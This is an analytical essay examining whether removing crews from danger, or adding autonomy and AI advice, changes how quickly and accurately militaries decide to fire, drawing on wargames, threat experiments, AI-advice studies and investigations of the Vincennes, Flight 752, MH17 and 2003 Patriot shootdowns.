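Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that drone operations are less likely to grow into wider conflicts than similar crewed operations, but that leaders start drone operations more often. In a talk that Vercesi (2026), in *The Remote Revolution*, summarised for Boston University, he called the restraint that follows the loss of a machine the "escalation control effect". He called the greater readiness to start confrontations when one's own people are safe the "moral hazard effect". Economists use "moral hazard" for the similar tendency of insured people to take more risks.

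According to the reviewer Amer Alnajar, the book draws on the 28-player wargames, seven survey experiments (one with 1,609 online participants) and historical cases from the Cold War and Israel's operations against its neighbours. Alnajar admires the research but objects that Lin-Greenberg never combines the two effects to judge whether total violence rises or falls. The experiments measure responses to one incident at a time, so they cannot show whether more frequent confrontations outweigh the restraint in each.

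An incident can also begin with a drone and draw in crewed aircraft. In February 2018, Israel shot down an Iranian drone in Israeli airspace and sent jets to strike the Syrian base that had launched it, according to CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics*. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16. Both crew members survived, but Israel attacked 12 more targets. The larger response to the lost F-16 fits Lin-Greenberg's survey, in which officers reacted more strongly to the loss of a crewed plane even when the pilot lived. But Israel had already struck the base in response to a drone incursion, so the absence of a crew did not prevent escalation.

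Removing an aircraft's crew also affects how the other side responds. In one of Lin-Greenberg's surveys, officers were five times as likely to shoot down an Iranian Shahed 129 drone as an equally threatening crewed Su-25 jet, according to Alnajar. The former operators and policymakers CSIS consulted largely agreed that a naval commander would be quicker to fire on an approaching drone than on a crewed aircraft, for a practical reason as well as a moral one. A pilot who sees a fighter alongside can recognize the warning and turn away, but a drone's distant operator may not feel threatened by the fighter, or even see it, so the commander has fewer options short of firing.

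European governments have recently behaved similarly. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* notes that NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down.

A drone may therefore give its owner more time to decide and its opponent less. A hasty decision by the opponent kills no one if the target really is a drone. But a crew that fires readily at drones must tell them from aircraft with people aboard, and checking takes time.

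### Autonomy as a signal

RAND, an American research institute, ran a wargame in which players could choose how much autonomy to give their weapons. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports that players used the settings to signal resolve and commitment during a conflict. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to unintended escalation.

The players used the settings in a way that fits the incentive in the simple game between two forces, where each side wants to convince the other that it will act fast whatever happens. Automatic fire makes that threat believable because it removes the chance to hesitate. Suppose a fleet tries to deter a rival by programming its missile batteries to destroy any launcher that fires, and the rival fires a warning shot wide of the fleet. A commander might recognise the warning and wait, but the batteries will strike back before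 the commander has had time to think, and the rival will see a deliberate attack.

RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding rivals' signals, especially signals meant to calm a crisis. AI models have become far better at interpreting language and context since 2020, so this concern may have weakened. Speed remains a problem, because even a machine that reads signals well can act before a government has decided what it wants. A single exploratory game can show that such an accident is possible, but not how likely it is.

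RAND also concluded that crewed systems may be better for deterrence than uncrewed ones. A government shows commitment by putting its own people in the path of an attack. If it replaces them with machines, it may feel it has to show commitment another way, and RAND's players did so with autonomy settings. In that case, removing people from danger could encourage faster decisions.

A larger experiment found no sign that a rival's AI makes people rush. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a game with 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security. They advised a fictional nuclear power whose rival was threatening its ally. Researchers randomly assigned the players to two groups and told only one about the rival's AI capabilities. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, economic, military and information measures. The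 two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and both groups looked for ways to calm the crisis, though players who did not know what the rival's AI could do used diplomacy more.

This is limited evidence against Horowitz's argument that uncertainty about a rival's speed could tempt a government to strike first. With about 15 people in each group, only a very large difference was likely to show up. The rival also followed a script and escalated whatever the players did. Players couldn't gain by acting before it or lose by waiting, so the game left out the competitive pressure that is supposed to speed up decisions.

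Another RAND exercise, described in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), adapted a commercial board game about ground combat between American and Russian forces. Players took advantage of the robotic vehicles having no crew by sending them ahead as armed scouts, and often used them explicitly as bait. This is close to what supporters of uncrewed weapons have in mind.

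But compared with crewed and fully autonomous vehicles, the remotely operated ones had weaknesses that an enemy could easily exploit. The rules included jamming, which can cut the link between a vehicle and its operator. A commander who expects jamming has a reason to let the vehicle decide for itself. The operator would still be safe but could no longer wait and look again.

### Danger to the person who fires

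Nobody in these wargames could get hurt, and Lin-Greenberg's players had no opposing team. He acknowledges that low stakes may make players take more risks than they would in a real crisis. Comparing two versions of the same game removes part of this problem, because players in both know it is a game, but fear is still missing from both. Wargames can therefore show which arguments officers find persuasive and what plans they would recommend, but they are a poor way to study how fear affects decisions.

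Experiments with police officers come closer to testing how personal danger affects decisions. *Shoot or don't shoot?* (2012) describes a video test in which 36 officers faced suspects who appeared suddenly and either fired a gun or surrendered without one. In one condition, the researchers switched on a cannon that could hit the officers with small plastic bullets. When it was on, officers responded faster to armed suspects, shot less accurately and fired more often at people who were surrendering. The officers looked at the same things in both conditions, so the researchers concluded that anxious officers had relied more on what they expected to see than on what was in front of them.

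A smaller pilot experiment had similar results. In *Effects of anxiety on handgun shooting behavior of police officers* (2010), seven officers acted faster and shot less accurately when their opponent sometimes fired back with coloured soap cartridges. They also blinked more, and so spent more time with their eyes closed.

*Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight* (Hashemi, Gladwin and colleagues, 2019) tested how the threat of an electric shock affects decisions to shoot. The participants, 22 civilians and 54 police recruits, had to shoot an opponent who drew a gun and hold fire if he drew a phone. In some trials, they received a shock for a mistake or a late response. Both groups made their correct shots faster under this threat. Among the civilians, the average gain in speed was about 0.95 times the standard deviation of the gain across participants, which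 psychologists would call a large effect. The recruits also shot more unarmed opponents under threat, but the civilians did not clearly do so.

In this experiment, the recruits received a shock both for shooting a man with a phone and for failing to shoot a man with a gun. They therefore had no reason to prefer one mistake to the other, yet the threat still pushed them towards firing. This supports the part of the risk-removal claim about frightened people shooting too early. A soldier at a checkpoint has an additional reason to do so, because shooting an innocent driver does not endanger the soldier's own life, whereas failing to shoot an attacker can.

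Another experiment suggests that wargames might miss this effect because players only say what they would do. In *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior*, a suspect approached officers with either a plastic knife or an electrified one. The officers fired earlier when the knife was electrified. When they only had to say when they would shoot, the kind of knife made no difference.

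These experiments measured close-range reactions, lasting about a second, by people holding a gun. They show that danger makes people hurry, but not that people who are safe will use an extra ten minutes to check a target. No published experiment seems to have varied whether the operators of a remote weapon were in danger and measured how long they took to decide.

Such an experiment could use the police researchers' methods. Crews would guard a checkpoint with an armed robot, half standing near it within range of a plastic-bullet cannon and half sitting in another building. In half the sessions at each location, a live opponent could win money by firing first. If danger causes haste, the crews near the robot should fire sooner than those in the other building. If competition causes it, crews in both places should fire sooner when the opponent has money to win. The crucial comparison would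 be between the two locations in the competitive sessions. If the safe crews no longer took longer to fire than the endangered ones, competition would have eliminated the delay that safety produced.

### AI advice under a deadline

More experiments have tested how people use a machine's advice when they are short of time. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, which might be wrong, attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

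On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of all trials (20 of 516) and civilians in 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592), including trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task, experience with AI, and views of AI. Cadets were also more likely to change their answer when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this made almost no difference to civilians.

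The cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 percent right in practice, compared with 52 percent for the civilians, which is close to chance. People who are guessing have little to lose by taking advice. The adjustment for skill reduces this problem, but the result may still be partly due to the civilians' confusion rather than the cadets' training.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin count both cadets and civilians as rejecting correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because the number of trials is about what one would expect if the count included cases where the participant had already given the AI's answer and had nothing to change. It is safer to conclude that cadets can be fairly good at resisting a machine's mistakes when they have made up their own minds first. The experiment did not compare short deadlines with long ones,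 so it does not show how much haste matters.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) directly tested the effect of time pressure in a pathology experiment. Time pressure did not make participants give in to wrong AI advice more often, but it did move their answers closer to the AI's, which probably made their errors larger when the AI was wrong. AI help also appeared to reduce the overall decline in performance that time pressure caused. In targeting, a shift toward the AI's answer seems most likely when people have to give a number, such as how many civilians are in a building. A hurried analyst who would have said 12 might say 5 after seeing an AI estimate of 3.

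The timing of advice may matter too. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, showed 17 volunteers a virtual landscape from a drone's point of view and gave them 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object was a target. One AI assistant gave its opinion instantly, while a more accurate one gave its opinion after a delay.

| Share of correct answers | Instant AI | Delayed AI |
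|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| When the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |

Baker and colleagues think the delay let people form their own impression before receiving the AI's input. Because speed and accuracy changed together, the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from the delay. The sample was also small, and the volunteers, whose average age was 24, had no control over the drone.

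The researchers' simulation of group decisions suggests that adding reviewers catches fewer errors when the same false cue misleads many of them. They combined individual answers into simulated teams of eight. On trials where the AI was wrong, teams with the delayed AI still reached 100 percent accuracy, while teams with the instant AI reached only 74 percent because the false cue had misled many members at once. Suppose three reviewers are each wrong in 20 percent of cases and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 10 percent of cases. If one false cue misleads all three, the majority is wrong in 20 percent, the same as a single reviewer. An organisation that used its saved time for second opinions would therefore do better to hide the AI's answer from the reviewers until they had given their own.

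### What the US Air Force did with faster plans

The US Air Force has measured how much time AI can save in a series of experiments called DASH, in which software and people plan responses to the same military problems. In the second experiment, software produced recommendations in under 10 seconds and offered 30 times as many options as human teams, with similar accuracy, according to Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy*. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A commander who looked at each solution for 10 seconds would need 50 minutes to review one program's solutions to a single problem.

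Some errors in such plans are hard to spot. An Air Force official told Breaking Defense (2025) that AI planning software had made subtle mistakes, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. A reviewer needs expertise, and probably more than 10 seconds, to notice an error like that.

The third experiment produced better results. Nellis Air Force Base reports that AI systems made plans in under a minute and that 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind the experiments, said his team had seen no hallucinations, or invented information. The comparison somewhat favours AI because it sets the best system against typical human performance. Even so, people took far longer and did worse, so taking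 more time does not necessarily mean taking more care.

A commander could use the 18 minutes saved to check the plan or to ask for more plans. After the second experiment, Ohlund said the software's output would give commanders options to "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously", which suggests that the Air Force was at least as interested in striking more targets as in examining each one for longer.

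## Accident investigations: airliners shot down in 1988 and 2020

Much of the evidence about crews under real threat comes from investigations of their mistakes. After a military crew shoots down an airliner, investigators can compare radar recordings and radio tapes with the crew's memories. They can often establish the order and timing of events, and who knew what at each point.

Investigations can also correct the first official account. In July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially said the aircraft had been diving outside its normal air corridor. Investigators found that it had been climbing inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

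Investigations provide much less evidence of how often crews make such mistakes, because hardly anyone investigates a correct decision. Suppose only one crew with four minutes to identify an approaching aircraft has ever shot down an airliner. The error rate is 0.5 percent if 200 crews have been in that position and 25 percent if only four have, but the investigation would read the same in both cases.

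The US Department of Defense's official inquiry into the Vincennes, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), contains rare figures on routine encounters with aircraft. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, although more than 1,000 commercial flights used the area each week. Crews were evidently good at leaving airliners alone, but these figures cover challenges rather than decisions to fire, and the inquiry did not count how often a captain had come close to shooting. The figures also suggest why a crew might expect a threat, since the aircraft they had reason to challenge were very rarely airliners.

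### Seven minutes on the USS Vincennes

The US Navy was protecting tankers in the Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987, American commanders received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to wait to be shot at. By July 1988, they had also received warnings of a possible Iranian attack over the July 4 weekend. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that its air force shared with airlines.

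On the morning of 3 July, an Iranian gunboat fired towards the Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, went after the boats and opened fire at 06:43 GMT. Four minutes later, Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late, with 290 people aboard. The inquiry reconstructed what followed mainly from recordings from the Vincennes's Aegis system.

| Time (GMT) | Distance from ship | Altitude | Events on the Vincennes |
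|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 87 km | Taking off | Radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 74 km | 4,000 ft | The crew sends its first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 63 km | 6,200 ft | An operator reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14. One of the ship's two main guns jams |
| 06:51 | 54 km | 7,000 ft | Captain Will Rogers tells headquarters he will fire at 37 km unless the aircraft turns away. An officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
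| 06:52 | 37 km | 10,000 ft | Rogers holds his fire, and the warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 30 km | 11,200 ft | Crew members report that the aircraft is descending. Rogers decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 19 km | 12,950 ft | The ship launches two missiles, which hit the aircraft 15 km away |

The false F-14 report began with an IFF query aimed at the wrong place. The operator's equipment queried the area where an aircraft was when he selected it, and he had to move this area by hand as the aircraft flew on. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and did not move the area for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground at the airport probably answered, and unusual atmospheric conditions carried its signal to the ship. The code was one the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Aegis recorded only the airliner's civilian code throughout the flight.

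A sailor also looked for the flight in the airline timetable but missed it. In *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, Cox (2018) attributes this partly to the dark control room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure. Cox counts ten radio warnings, seven on a military distress frequency and three on the international one. The pilot was busy climbing and talking to air traffic controllers, and may not have heard any of them. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, only one warning was clear enough that he could not have thought it was for someone else. Another American ship sent it 40 seconds before the launch.

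### How the captain ran out of time

Crowe wrote that the aircraft was closing at 5 to 6 nautical miles (about 10 km) a minute. He thought the captain had to act before it came much closer than 19 km, so that the captain could fire again if the first shot missed and would stay outside the range of its missiles. With detection at 87 km, that left (87 − 19) ÷ 10, or just under seven minutes, to decide. This is close to the seven minutes and five seconds between detection and the decision to fire in the recordings.

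The ship had seven minutes, far longer than the 9 to 20 seconds that captains in the Red Sea later described, but Rogers had only part of that time. The US Department of Defense inquiry estimated that he knew of the possible threat for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided. He spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, put his real decision window at less than a minute.

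Rogers caused some of this shortage of time himself. The U.S. Naval Institute criticises the inquiry for dwelling on the last five minutes without examining why he had so little time. He had sailed towards the boats at top speed for half an hour and crossed into Iranian waters. The boats did not turn towards him until a minute after he had received permission to fire on them. Rogers said he wanted to bring his helicopter back under the ship's protection, and always denied entering Iranian waters, but Crowe later conceded that the ship's recordings showed that he had. At the airliner's speed, each extra 10 km between the ship and the airport would have given the crew about another minute.

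Rogers's air warfare officer wanted to fire when the aircraft reached 37 km, but Rogers waited about a minute and a half longer because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. Waiting helps a captain only if what he learns is more accurate than what he already believes, and the new information Rogers received in that time was the false report of a descent.

### A nearby frigate reached a different conclusion

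The frigate USS Sides was about 33 km from the Vincennes and shared its radar picture through a data link. Its commander, David Carlson, also believed that the aircraft was an F-14. He asked whether it was emitting radar signals, and it was not. He ordered his crew to point a missile-guidance radar at it, which usually made Iranian military pilots turn for home, but the aircraft kept going. It was also slow and climbing, and he knew of no case in which an F-14 had attacked a ship, so he judged that it was not a threat.

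Carlson therefore made the right decision even though he had the wrong identification. Some of his crew had read the civilian code correctly, but he learned this only around the time the Vincennes fired its missiles. He was astonished to hear Rogers announce that he would fire, but assumed that the more advanced ship had information he did not. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* quotes him regretting that he "did not think to push for a reevaluation" of the IFF reading.

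Carlson's judgment that the aircraft was harmless is the closest thing in the case to a correct decision that was investigated, and it fits the risk-removal claim. The aircraft was heading for the Vincennes while its course would take it past the Sides, and the inquiry lists that course among his reasons. But Carlson was also not fighting gunboats, and his crew were not shouting that the aircraft was diving. He might have been calmer because he was safer, or because he was less busy and had better information. One comparison between two ships cannot separate these explanations.

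Carlson also criticised Rogers severely, and said that officers in the Gulf called the Vincennes "Robo Cruiser" because of its aggressive behaviour. If he was right, another captain might have waited longer under the same pressure.

### Scenario fulfilment or a bad display

Several people reported that the aircraft was descending while their screens showed it climbing, which is the hardest fact to explain. The Navy sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist to help the investigators, and the two specialists suggested scenario fulfilment, in which people unconsciously distort new information to fit a story they already believe.

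The sailor coordinating tactical information on the Vincennes had heard the report that the aircraft was an F-14 and believed it. The aircraft ignored every warning and kept coming, as an attacker would. An attacker might also be expected to dive, and he began to report that it was diving. He feared that his superiors were too absorbed in the gunboats, so he used every gap on the internal radio circuit to warn them again, and by the end he was yelling. The air warfare officer passed the reports to Rogers without looking at the altitude on his screen. He later said that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". This was almost the reverse of automation bias, since the system's data was correct and the officer trusted his colleagues instead.

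The inquiry also suggested a simpler possibility, that the coordinator read out the aircraft's distance, which was falling, and others took it for altitude. He may also have confused the two numbers on his screen.

A third explanation concerns the numbers the ships' computers used to label aircraft. The Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474, but the Sides had already labelled it 4131, and the computers then adopted 4131 for both ships. The number 4474 soon reappeared on a distant aircraft, which Cox identifies as a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. According to Cox, when Rogers asked about 4474, meaning the airliner, he was given accurate information about the jet.

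The recordings offer some support for this. At 06:52, an operator on the Vincennes selected track number 4474 for five seconds, when that number belonged to an aircraft about 200 km away flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 to 450 knots, although the airliner was flying at only about 380. The inquiry denied that track numbers had been mixed up, on the grounds that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but this does not rule out confusion over 4474. The U.S. Naval Institute is also sceptical, because Rogers had announced his intention to fire before the old number reappeared. That is a good objection to the claim that the mix-up first made him suspicious, but a weaker one to the claim that it led to the later reports of a descent.

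In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the design of Aegis made such errors likely. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed the system, had pushed in the 1970s for a display showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. His managers refused, partly because screen space was limited and operators already had a lot to read. Controllers therefore had to work out the change in their heads during combat by comparing altitudes from different moments. Jaffe told Ding that the Navy's review of the software requirements was one meeting of a few hours. Jaffe was recalling a decades-old dispute in which he had taken a side, but Crowe also recommended in 1988 that the Navy consider showing on its large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

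These explanations have different implications for the risk-removal claim. If fear made the crew think the airliner was diving, operators in a safe building should make fewer mistakes of this kind, and software might make none, as Arkin hoped. If the display or the reused number caused the mistake, a safe crew with the same equipment could make it too. The causes can also combine, because people who expect an attack are less likely to question a number that seems to confirm it.

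It is unclear how much the false reports that the airliner was descending mattered. Crist thought the last one "may have been pivotal", while Crowe doubted that it was decisive. The inquiry concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis.

Investigators could not settle these questions because important evidence was missing or unreliable. They could not recover what Rogers and his two main advisers had displayed on their consoles. Several witnesses remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet before or during the engagement, but it passed that altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell towards the sea. Ding adds that military boards of inquiry tend to avoid questions about how a system was designed and bought, because the officers who staff them do not want to implicate senior officials. The 153-page report on the Vincennes never mentions RCA.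 Aegis ships have made mistakes since, including shooting down an American fighter in 2024.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the American killing of General Qasem Soleimani. Iranian air defence units were on alert for a counterattack, but the government left its airspace open to airliners. A few hours later, a unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot down a Boeing 737 minutes after it took off from Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran admitted responsibility only after several days and said it had mistaken the airliner for an American missile, according to WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020).

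Iran's civil aviation authority traced the mistake to a misaligned radar. The crew of a Tor-M1, a vehicle that carries both a radar and short-range missiles, had moved the vehicle and failed to realign its radar correctly. Binnie (2020) reports that the error was 107 degrees, though Iran's final report later gave 105. An airliner climbing away from the city's main airport therefore appeared to be in a different place and flying in a different direction. Checking whether the aircraft had come from the airport would normally have helped to identify it as civilian, but the radar error made it look more like a threat.

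The German broadcaster DW quoted the authority as saying that the misalignment "initiated a hazard chain". The operator classified the aircraft as a threat and tried to report it to his command centre, but the message did not get through. He then fired without the required approval. Iran's final report, published in March 2021, says that the first missile damaged the aircraft's systems but left the crew unharmed, and they tried to control the plane. Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims* reports that a second missile exploded 12 seconds later and probably did not affect the plane.

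Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said three days after the shootdown that the operator had only ten seconds to decide. Hajizadeh had an interest in stressing the time pressure, but even if the figure is right, it covers only the last decision. The crew could have aligned the radar when they moved the vehicle, and commanders could have tested the communications link beforehand. A climbing airliner also behaves differently from a cruise missile, which normally flies close to the ground, though an operator expecting an attack may not consider this.

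Canada, which lost 55 citizens, objected that Iran had blamed a low-level crew for failures higher up. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* found no evidence that Iran had planned the shootdown, but it held Iranian civilian and military authorities responsible for decisions that made the mistake possible, above all keeping the airspace open while expecting an attack. An annex covers the explanations that officials and others have offered for keeping it open.

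This objection is strong because closing the airspace would have protected Flight 752 however badly the crew had aligned their radar, and the government had hours to do it. Iran was also investigating its own armed forces, as the United States had done in 1988. The Canadian team was independent of Iran but could not question the operator or examine the launcher, so it had to rely on intelligence and public information. Neither investigation can therefore show conclusively whether the operator panicked, misunderstood his orders or believed that he had no choice.

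### Malaysia Airlines Flight 17

A crew can make this kind of mistake without being under time pressure. On 17 July 2014, a Buk missile fired from territory held by Russian-backed separatists destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people aboard. A Dutch court later concluded that the crew had probably meant to hit a Ukrainian military aircraft. The crew have never testified publicly, so outsiders don't know how long they had to decide or how frightened they were. A Buk launcher normally works with a separate search radar and a command vehicle, but this one appears to have operated alone, with little means of telling an airliner from a military transport. Bode and Watts, who include the case in their study of air defence failures, argue that operators need to understand the situation well enough to have meaningful control over a weapon. This crew probably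 lacked that understanding. More time would have helped only if they had used it to contact someone who could see civilian air traffic, and removing the crew from the launcher would not have given them that information.

### What an uncrewed launcher would have changed

If the Vincennes had carried no crew, Rogers would still have had other people to protect. The Elmer Montgomery was close by, and some of his officers thought the aircraft had turned towards it. The US Department of Defense inquiry concluded that commanding the other two ships had increased his sense of responsibility. As long as any of the three ships had sailors aboard, people could have died if he waited. He also expected an attack, so competition may have sped up his decision too.

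An empty ship might have helped less directly. The Iranian boats carried machine guns and rockets, which mainly threatened people and exposed equipment, so an operator on shore could have paid less attention to them and more to the aircraft. The rules of engagement might also have been less permissive, because the Navy revised them after the attack on the Stark killed 37 sailors. But a commander might have been even more willing to send an empty ship after the gunboats, consistent with Lin-Greenberg's moral hazard effect. The airliner would then have flown over the same fight.

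The Iranian operator had less reason to fear for himself, because a cruise missile approaching Tehran would more likely have been aimed at a base or a government building than at his vehicle. He probably hurried more out of a duty to protect others. Moving him to a bunker would not have removed that duty, and it would have made the launcher depend on a communications link, when one had already failed that morning. The launcher's designers would have had to decide in advance what it should do if it lost contact. A launcher that could not fire without approval would have spared Flight 752, but an enemy could disable it by jamming the link. A launcher that fired on its own whenever it lost contact could have shot down the same airliner, even with no crew inside the launcher.

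## Accident investigations: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the Vincennes, people misread the situation although the computer had tracked the airliner correctly. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, the error began with the computers of American Patriot batteries, which misidentified two friendly jets as enemy missiles in separate incidents. The soldiers in charge believed the computers, and three airmen died. The soldiers thought different people were in danger in each of these two shootdowns, so comparing them gives a rough test of the claim that removing people from danger slows decisions.

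### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station in a van, where two soldiers control engagements. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. When the radar finds an object, the computer tracks it and compares its flight path with the profiles of known threats. If the object doesn't reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, the computer is more likely to classify it as hostile. The crew then see a symbol for the type of object the software has matched it to.

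According to John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), a Patriot battery can run in semi-automatic mode, where it fires only if an operator authorises it, or in a supervised automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He considers the automatic mode close to all-or-nothing because it gives operators few opportunities to influence an engagement.

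Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. No friendly aircraft fly that high, but Patriot works lower, in crowded airspace. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews began using it in combat in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to control every step.

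By 2003, Patriot's main job was stopping ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, the batteries in the Iraq campaign had no general assignment to shoot down aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

### A Tornado with a silent transponder

In the early hours of 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what a board of inquiry learned from the wreckage, the flight recorder and witnesses.

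The Tornado had just begun to descend when a Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. The crew sent an IFF query, got no answer and launched an interceptor. It hit the Tornado at about 5,500 metres, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

The battery was there mainly to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles, but its rules of engagement also allowed it to fire in self-defence. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence and punished nobody. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but thought the rules did too little to prevent fire on friendly aircraft.

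The board also found a series of other failures, most of which someone could have corrected well before the crew had to decide.

| Safeguard | What went wrong | When someone could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF reply | The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about | Before the mission or just after take-off |
| Unencrypted IFF reply | The battery had not loaded the codes | Before the mission |
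| Computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles | They covered missiles from all over the world, not only those Iraq might have | Before the war |
| Information from headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | Before the battery began operating |
| Flight route | Planners did not allow for the positions of Patriot batteries | Before the mission |
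| Crew's judgment | Training stressed quick reactions and trust in the system, not false alarms | Before the war |

The missing unencrypted codes may not have mattered that night. The board thought the transponder had most likely lost power, in which case it might not have answered an unencrypted query either.

The time available to the crew is uncertain. The board put it at about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may cover different intervals, such as the whole engagement and the final decision. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. If a question and its answer took 40 seconds by that route, for example, the crew could have asked about the aircraft in one minute but not in 10 seconds.

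The board also believed that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. When Captain Rogers of the Vincennes waited, he received a false report, but the Patriot crew would probably have received better information. In this case, even a short delay could have saved lives.

### An F-16 fires on a Patriot

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, as Jeffrey Ding recounts in *Machine Failing*, but the missile hurt nobody.

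Here the pilot was the one in danger. A pilot who thought an enemy missile was about to launch had good reason to attack first, whereas the owner of an empty aircraft could have risked losing it while someone checked who was operating the radar. But many pilots in Iraq had also come to expect Patriot radars to lock on to them. According to Ding, this happened so often that they feared flying in areas that Patriots covered. A shared map of friendly batteries might have done as much to prevent the attack as removing the pilot.

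### A missile that did not exist

UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old Navy pilot, listed American Patriots among his main concerns in his last email home. On 2 April, he was near Karbala in central Iraq, flying an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units put their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look at each target before the system engaged it. They introduced this form of tactical patience without moving any crews out of danger.

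The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of what happened next. One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front also reported a missile, and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

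There was no missile, and investigators later blamed interference between radars. Ding explains that when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile track. The batteries' reports were therefore not independent, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

According to Hawley, the officer directing the battle at the command centre then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare to fire, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's own radar seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found White's jet instead.

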